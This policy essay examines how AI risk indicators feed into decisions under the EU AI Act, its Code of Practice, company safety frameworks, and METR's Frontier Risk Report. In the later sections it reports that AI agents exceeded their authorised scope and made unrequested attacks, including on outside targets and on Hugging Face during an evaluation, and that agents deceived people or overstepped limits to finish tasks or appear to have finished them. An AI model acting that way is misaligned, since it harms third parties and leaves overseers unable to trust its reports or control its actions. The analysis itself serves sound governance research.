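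Carpenter (2026), in *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, notes that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and argues that it should run the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. Estimating the cost of a specified event is easier than estimating its likelihood. These cost estimates could show whether a composite score gives the right weight to harms of very different size. In Concordia AI's index, for example, a 10% rise counts the same for chemical risks as for biological ones, although an epidemic, unlike a chemical attack, spreads beyond where it starts.

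## How AI indicators lead to decisions in companies and under EU law

Legislators and AI companies already act on indicators of AI risk, even though there is no record of disasters to test them against. The EU AI Act uses training compute to determine which models carry extra duties. The companies that build those models use capability tests to decide whether to release them and with what safeguards.

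### The EU's compute threshold

Article 51 of the EU AI Act classifies a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities. The Act presumes a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A model with 100 billion parameters crosses this threshold when trained on about 17 trillion tokens.

A company can still sell a model that crosses the threshold, but it takes on extra duties. According to CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, the provider (the company offering the model) must test the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware from attack. These duties are costly, but if a model is wrongly classified, they do much less damage than a ban would. They therefore suit a threshold based on compute, which is a weak measure of what a model can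 do.

Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider has two weeks to notify the Commission after its model meets the condition, or after it learns that the model will. With the notification, the provider may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The provider has to prove this, and the Commission decides. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the argument must rest on the model's capabilities.

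The Commission can also designate a model that has not crossed the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. It must consider the criteria listed in the European Union's *Annex XIII* (2024). The first three are the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and the training compute, which officials may estimate from cost, time or energy use. The annex has no formula for combining the criteria, so designation is closer to a board using its judgement to read a dashboard than to an automatic trigger.

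| Step | Who acts | Room for judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Presuming high-impact capabilities above 10²⁵ operations | Nobody needs to, since the presumption is automatic | None, apart from how to count the compute |
| Notifying the Commission | The provider, within two weeks | Very little |
| Contesting the presumption | The provider argues, the Commission decides | Wide |
| Designating another model | The Commission, using the listed criteria | Wide |
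| Reassessing a designation | The Commission, if the provider asks after at least six months | Wide, but the provider must give new reasons |
| Changing the threshold | The Commission, when this is necessary to reflect the state of the art | Wide, especially over timing |

The Act's automatic threshold is getting out of date because it stays at 10²⁵ operations, while the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities moves with the frontier. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety code for these models assumed that the duties would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. In a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they cite estimates that hundreds of models will pass the threshold within a few years. Most of those would be false alarms under the Act's own definition. The experts asked the Commission to update the threshold, consider additional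 thresholds based on capability, and give companies a quick way to contest the presumption.

The Commission has been slow to update the Act's compute threshold. In February, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) reported that an internal note prioritised a review of the threshold, but not work on the criteria for systemic risk. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that by April the Commission had still not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one and tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months. As of 27 July 2026, the threshold in the Act was still 10²⁵ floating-point operations.

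If the number stays the same, officials have to rely more on judgement, because each provider with an outdated model has a reason to contest its classification. Officials need time and technical skill to assess those claims. The drafting experts wanted 100 people in the safety unit of the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. They also complained that nobody there was assigned to follow developments at the frontier.

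### Risk tiers in the Code of Practice

The Act requires providers to reduce systemic risks but doesn't say how much risk is too much. The EU's *Code of Practice* for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives providers a procedure for deciding. Signing is voluntary, but CSET explains that regulators will presume that a company following the Code complies with the Act, which is a strong incentive to sign. OpenAI, Google, Mistral and Anthropic voiced support when the Code came out, while Meta refused to sign.

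Signatories must assess at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each, they define *risk tiers*, levels of danger described mainly by what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must lie above the model's present level, so that the company has said what it would regard as more dangerous before it builds such a model. The company must also estimate when it will exceed the highest tier that any of its models has reached.

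The company then explains how it uses the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable. It has to include a safety margin for three kinds of uncertainty: the model may improve after the test, the test may have missed some of the model's ability, and users may get around the safeguards. If a tier begins at 50% on a test of hacking tasks, and the company thinks better elicitation could add 15 points, it should treat a model that scores 35% as having reached the tier.

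If the company finds a risk unacceptable, it may not proceed until it has fixed the problem. It must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards, and assess the risk again. This trigger is automatic, but the company chooses the threshold. CSET accepts this and sees the main benefit as requiring companies to set the threshold beforehand, so that they can't relax it just before a release.

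The Code also gives companies a lot of freedom in how they express risk estimates. An estimate can be a probability distribution, a range of probabilities paired with a range of costs, or just the word "moderate". METR's template of sample wording for frameworks describes an unacceptable tier as one where the risk would be unacceptable without adequate safeguards. That description is circular without a named capability and a test, though the template later names capabilities, such as carrying out cyberattacks autonomously.

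Before release, the company sends the AI Office a report that justifies its decision, describes how it was made, and lists the conditions under which the justification would fail. The list is especially useful because officials can then watch for those conditions. The public sees much less because companies publish summaries only in limited circumstances, and CSET criticises this for reducing outside scrutiny. National authorities must publicly explain any departure from the guide for bank capital buffers, whereas AI companies mostly explain their decisions to one regulator.

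Independent testers are a partial remedy. The company must give an adequate number of them free access to its model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe. It normally cannot delay their findings for more than 30 business days.

### From a risk tolerance to paired indicators

Tiers need some basis, or a company could set them above the level its next model will reach. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes a basis borrowed from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company first states its *risk tolerance*, the amount of harm it will accept, preferably as a probability multiplied by a severity. Where severity is hard to quantify, it can describe an event and state the highest probability it will accept. The paper's example is a chance of no more than 10%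 a year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

The company cannot measure that probability directly, so it translates it into two kinds of measurement. A *key risk indicator* is a measurable sign of danger, such as a model's score on a set of hacking tasks. A *key control indicator* measures how well the safeguards work, such as the share of attacks they stop. When the risk indicator reaches a threshold, the control indicator has to reach a matching one.

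Suppose a company accepts a 2% yearly chance of a certain attack. Experts estimate that a model scoring 60 on the hacking test would raise the chance to 20% without safeguards. The safeguards must then stop 90% of attacks to bring the chance back to 2%. If a model scoring 80 would raise it to 40%, they must stop 95%. A company whose best safeguards stop 90% can therefore build the first model but not the second. Campos and colleagues note that any two of the accepted risk, the model's capability and the strength of the safeguards determine the third. They add that developers have few strong safeguards to choose from, so in practice the main thing they can adjust is the model's capability. If the safeguards are too weak, development stops until they improve.

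Using AI indicators to make decisions depends on converting test scores into probabilities. Campos and colleagues suggest asking experts which cybersecurity task a model would have to complete to add ten percentage points to a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large American company. Results on a test built from such tasks would correspond to a stated change in real-world risk, unlike results on an ordinary benchmark. The experts could still be wrong, as the virologists were about the laboratory trial.

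### Why risk estimates should inform the thresholds

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, agree that the amount of harm ultimately matters most, but have less trust in estimates of it. They argue that compute should only be used to select models for closer examination, because it is easy to count but far removed from harm. Capability should trigger most decisions, because it is closer to harm and testers can measure it fairly well. A *risk threshold*, which is a direct limit on the likelihood and severity of harm, is the ideal basis for a decision, but nobody can yet estimate the risk reliably enough.

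Other industries do use risk thresholds. American aviation rules allow a catastrophic failure no more than once in a billion flight hours. In the British nuclear industry, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Between the two, an operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of reducing it further is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Even in these industries, regulators disagree about how much risk to accept. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the yearly likelihood they accept ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion.

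AI developers have little accident data. They know what their models can do and how people use them, but governments know more about potential attackers. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies set risk thresholds, use them to help choose capability thresholds, and then base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. Risk estimates should "inform, but not determine" those decisions.

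The two papers disagree about how far to rely on uncertain risk estimates. In the example above, if experts' estimates of the danger from the unguarded model range from 1% to 20%, the safeguards may need to stop anywhere from none of the attacks to 90% of them. A range that wide is realistic, since the forecasters surveyed about the laboratory trial differed 200-fold over the risk of an outbreak. Koessler and colleagues are therefore right to be cautious for now. But a company that never writes down a risk tolerance cannot explain why it set its capability threshold where it did, and asking for a written tolerance forces the company to state its assumptions.

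Risk thresholds also give companies a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates or require outside assessors. They also suggest having different people estimate different steps of an attack, so that nobody can manipulate the overall estimate.

The choice of baseline is a subtler problem. Suppose any of five companies could release a model that raises the yearly chance of an attack from 1% to 3%. The first release adds two percentage points, and later ones add almost nothing. If each company measures its own contribution assuming a rival will release first, all five can call their release acceptable. Koessler and colleagues warn of this reasoning, and some companies have since written such reasoning into their policies.

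### What company frameworks commit to

A company's *safety framework* is the public document in which it says how it will manage severe risks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the fullest comparison of these documents, researchers at SaferAI, the organisation behind Campos and colleagues' scheme, scored twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria derived from that scheme. They scored each criterion from 0% (no mention) to 100% (the highest possible standard). One or two researchers did the first scoring, and two others checked it for consistency. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

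Numerical thresholds were rare, as the scores on these criteria show:

| What the framework should state | Result for the twelve companies |
|---|---|
| A risk tolerance as probability and severity | None scored above 10% |
| Numerical thresholds for dangerous capability | Eight scored 10% or below |
| Numerical thresholds for safeguards against misuse | None scored above 10% |
| Numerical thresholds for security against theft | Ten scored 0% |

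OpenAI set one of the few numerical capability thresholds, for AI that improves AI. A model would reach it by making a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months. More often, companies set the threshold at "meaningful uplift" without specifying how much that was. OpenAI also defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, but did not say what chance of such harm it would accept.

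The commitments to stop were weak too. No company scored above 50% on promising to halt development when its safeguards fell short. xAI said only that it "may" shut a system down temporarily. OpenAI and Anthropic allowed themselves to judge their safeguards relative to what competitors were doing. It was often unclear who had the final say, and the median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was 0%.

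The scores measure only what is in the documents. A company may be more careful than its framework suggests, or may break its promises, and a well-written threshold may still be far too high. SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, which came third. Still, the finding about numbers needs little interpretation, because readers can check whether a document contains them.

xAI shows how little a company's own numbers may bind it. Its draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025, it released Grok 4, whose results on cyber tests exceeded them, and the final framework, published the next month, left them out. Under the Code of Practice, a signatory that changes its framework must at least record what it changed and why.

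California's SB-53 gives frameworks some legal force, with fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own. That could make companies keep their promises, but it could also lead them to make weaker, vaguer ones, because violations of vague commitments are hard to prove.

### OpenAI and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's framework has two main levels of dangerous capability, High and the more severe Critical. In February 2026, the company treated a model launch as High in cybersecurity for the first time, as a precaution, according to its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026) reported on 7 August that OpenAI "cannot rule out" that its unreleased GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical. The company paused any internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls.

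OpenAI acted because it could not rule the danger out, which was a sensible way to use an uncertain test. If it had waited for proof, its staff would have kept working under the weaker controls with a model that might already have crossed the threshold.

On 1 September, OpenAI rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity, the highest level in its framework and a first for its models. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber abilities. Two days later, the company began releasing a version that refuses advanced cyber requests. The rating therefore led to a restricted release, but OpenAI itself judged both the danger and the restrictions. SaferAI's researchers had found that the 2025 framework described security measures in detail for High models but not for Critical ones, so outsiders had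 little to compare the restrictions with.

The UK's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), the model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A threshold for hacking skill would not detect this tendency, because an equally skilled model might stay within its instructions.

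OpenAI's later decisions responded more to such behaviour than to how capable its models were. In August, it announced a two-week pause in part of its training after finding that its agents had probably attacked the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. In late September, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) said that the company had dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

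### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but it removed the promise in the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Under the new version, the company would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

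Under the old rule, Anthropic had to know how dangerous its model was and how well its safeguards worked. It now also has to judge how far behind its rivals are. Outsiders have little data on this, and the company has a commercial interest in the answer. The argument for the change is that a pause by one company does little good if a less careful one takes the lead. The difficulty, as with baselines, is that every company in a close race can give the same reason for continuing.

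SaferAI's researchers had scored the previous version of Anthropic's framework, and Anthropic was among the four companies with the highest score for their commitment to halt. Anthropic removed that commitment within a year, although its framework had been the best rated.

Anthropic may still pause without the pledge. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August 2026, it said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. But such pauses are now harder for outsiders to predict, and it is harder to show that the company failed to pause when it should have.

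The new policy relies more on published risk reports, which outsiders can challenge. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February report about the risk of its models automating research. METR wrote one review of the original text and another of the changes it expected Anthropic to make, and promised a further review if the final changes affected its opinion. Such a review can improve the reasoning behind a decision, but it doesn't give the reviewer power to stop a release.

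### METR's judgement without a score

METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, is broader than a review of one company's argument. It assesses whether AI agents at four leading developers could start operating without permission. It considers what the agents can do, whether they would try to operate this way, and whether safeguards would stop them.

METR based the first part on six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and information from the companies about their own use of agents. The agents could finish software projects that take people days or weeks when progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategy, stealth and predicting an opponent. For the second part, METR collected real incidents and charted each by how far the agent had exceeded its instructions and how much it had hidden. Agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped limits to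 finish the task or appear to have finished it. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain lasting power. For the third part, METR found that monitoring caught many harmful actions but varied in quality.

METR did not weight these findings and add them up. It found that the agents could plausibly start a small unauthorised operation, but could not hide a large one from an active investigation or keep one going against a determined effort to shut it down. It expected more robust operations to become much more plausible within months.

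A written conclusion suits the evidence better than an average, which would let weak stealth offset strong programming and from which a company could not tell what to fix. The conclusion lists the defences that still work, so readers know which changes would increase the risk. METR could also repeat the exercise every few months for a whole company, including models the company never releases. The EU's reports, by contrast, are due before a model goes on the market.

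However, the conclusion leads to action only if a company chooses to act. METR did not say beforehand which findings should lead to a pause, and two careful readers could disagree about whether "plausibly" is alarming. Companies that gave access voluntarily could also refuse it next time.

### Rules and judgement when the developer decides

An AI developer that judges its own model stands to gain from the release, whereas bank supervisors who delay may be timid or under political pressure but do not own the bank. This strengthens the case for fixing thresholds in advance, since a company could otherwise look at a result first and then find reasons to call it tolerable. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) argues that defining an unacceptable level of risk forces people to decide how much they will accept, and that tiers set definite points at which stricter precautions begin.

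But a threshold does little to restrain a company that can rewrite it. In both the xAI and Anthropic cases, the company changed its rule without having to ask anyone, so the cases are better evidence of this problem than of any weakness in the indicators. A regulator could prevent such changes, which indicators alone could not, by requiring notice before a company relaxes a threshold and by refusing changes made once test results are known.

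Fixed numbers also have problems, even when a legislature sets them, as with the EU's compute threshold. Hacking scores and uplift results go out of date too, and a skill test does not measure the tendency that led to Astra's unrequested attacks. Experts can consider such evidence as soon as it appears. Banning a release whenever one score crosses a line would therefore be premature for most risks.

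Koessler and colleagues describe a middle course. A company that crosses a threshold must either notify its board or a regulator, who may have the power to veto the release, or carry out deeper tests with outsiders. The threshold then determines who must review the model, and people with less to gain from its release decide what happens to it. An imperfect indicator is good enough for this purpose because a false alarm leads only to a few weeks of review. The indicator can still miss a danger, so the reviewers also need the right to step in when no threshold has been crossed, as the Commission can by designating a model below 10²⁵ operations.

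The EU has parts of this arrangement. Its Code requires companies to declare tiers early and explain their decisions to the AI Office, but still lets them set the acceptable level of risk. Campos et al. and Koessler et al. think regulators should ultimately set that level, as they do in aviation. Until they do, the AI Office could compare different companies' tiers for the same danger and ask the company with the most permissive tier to justify the difference.
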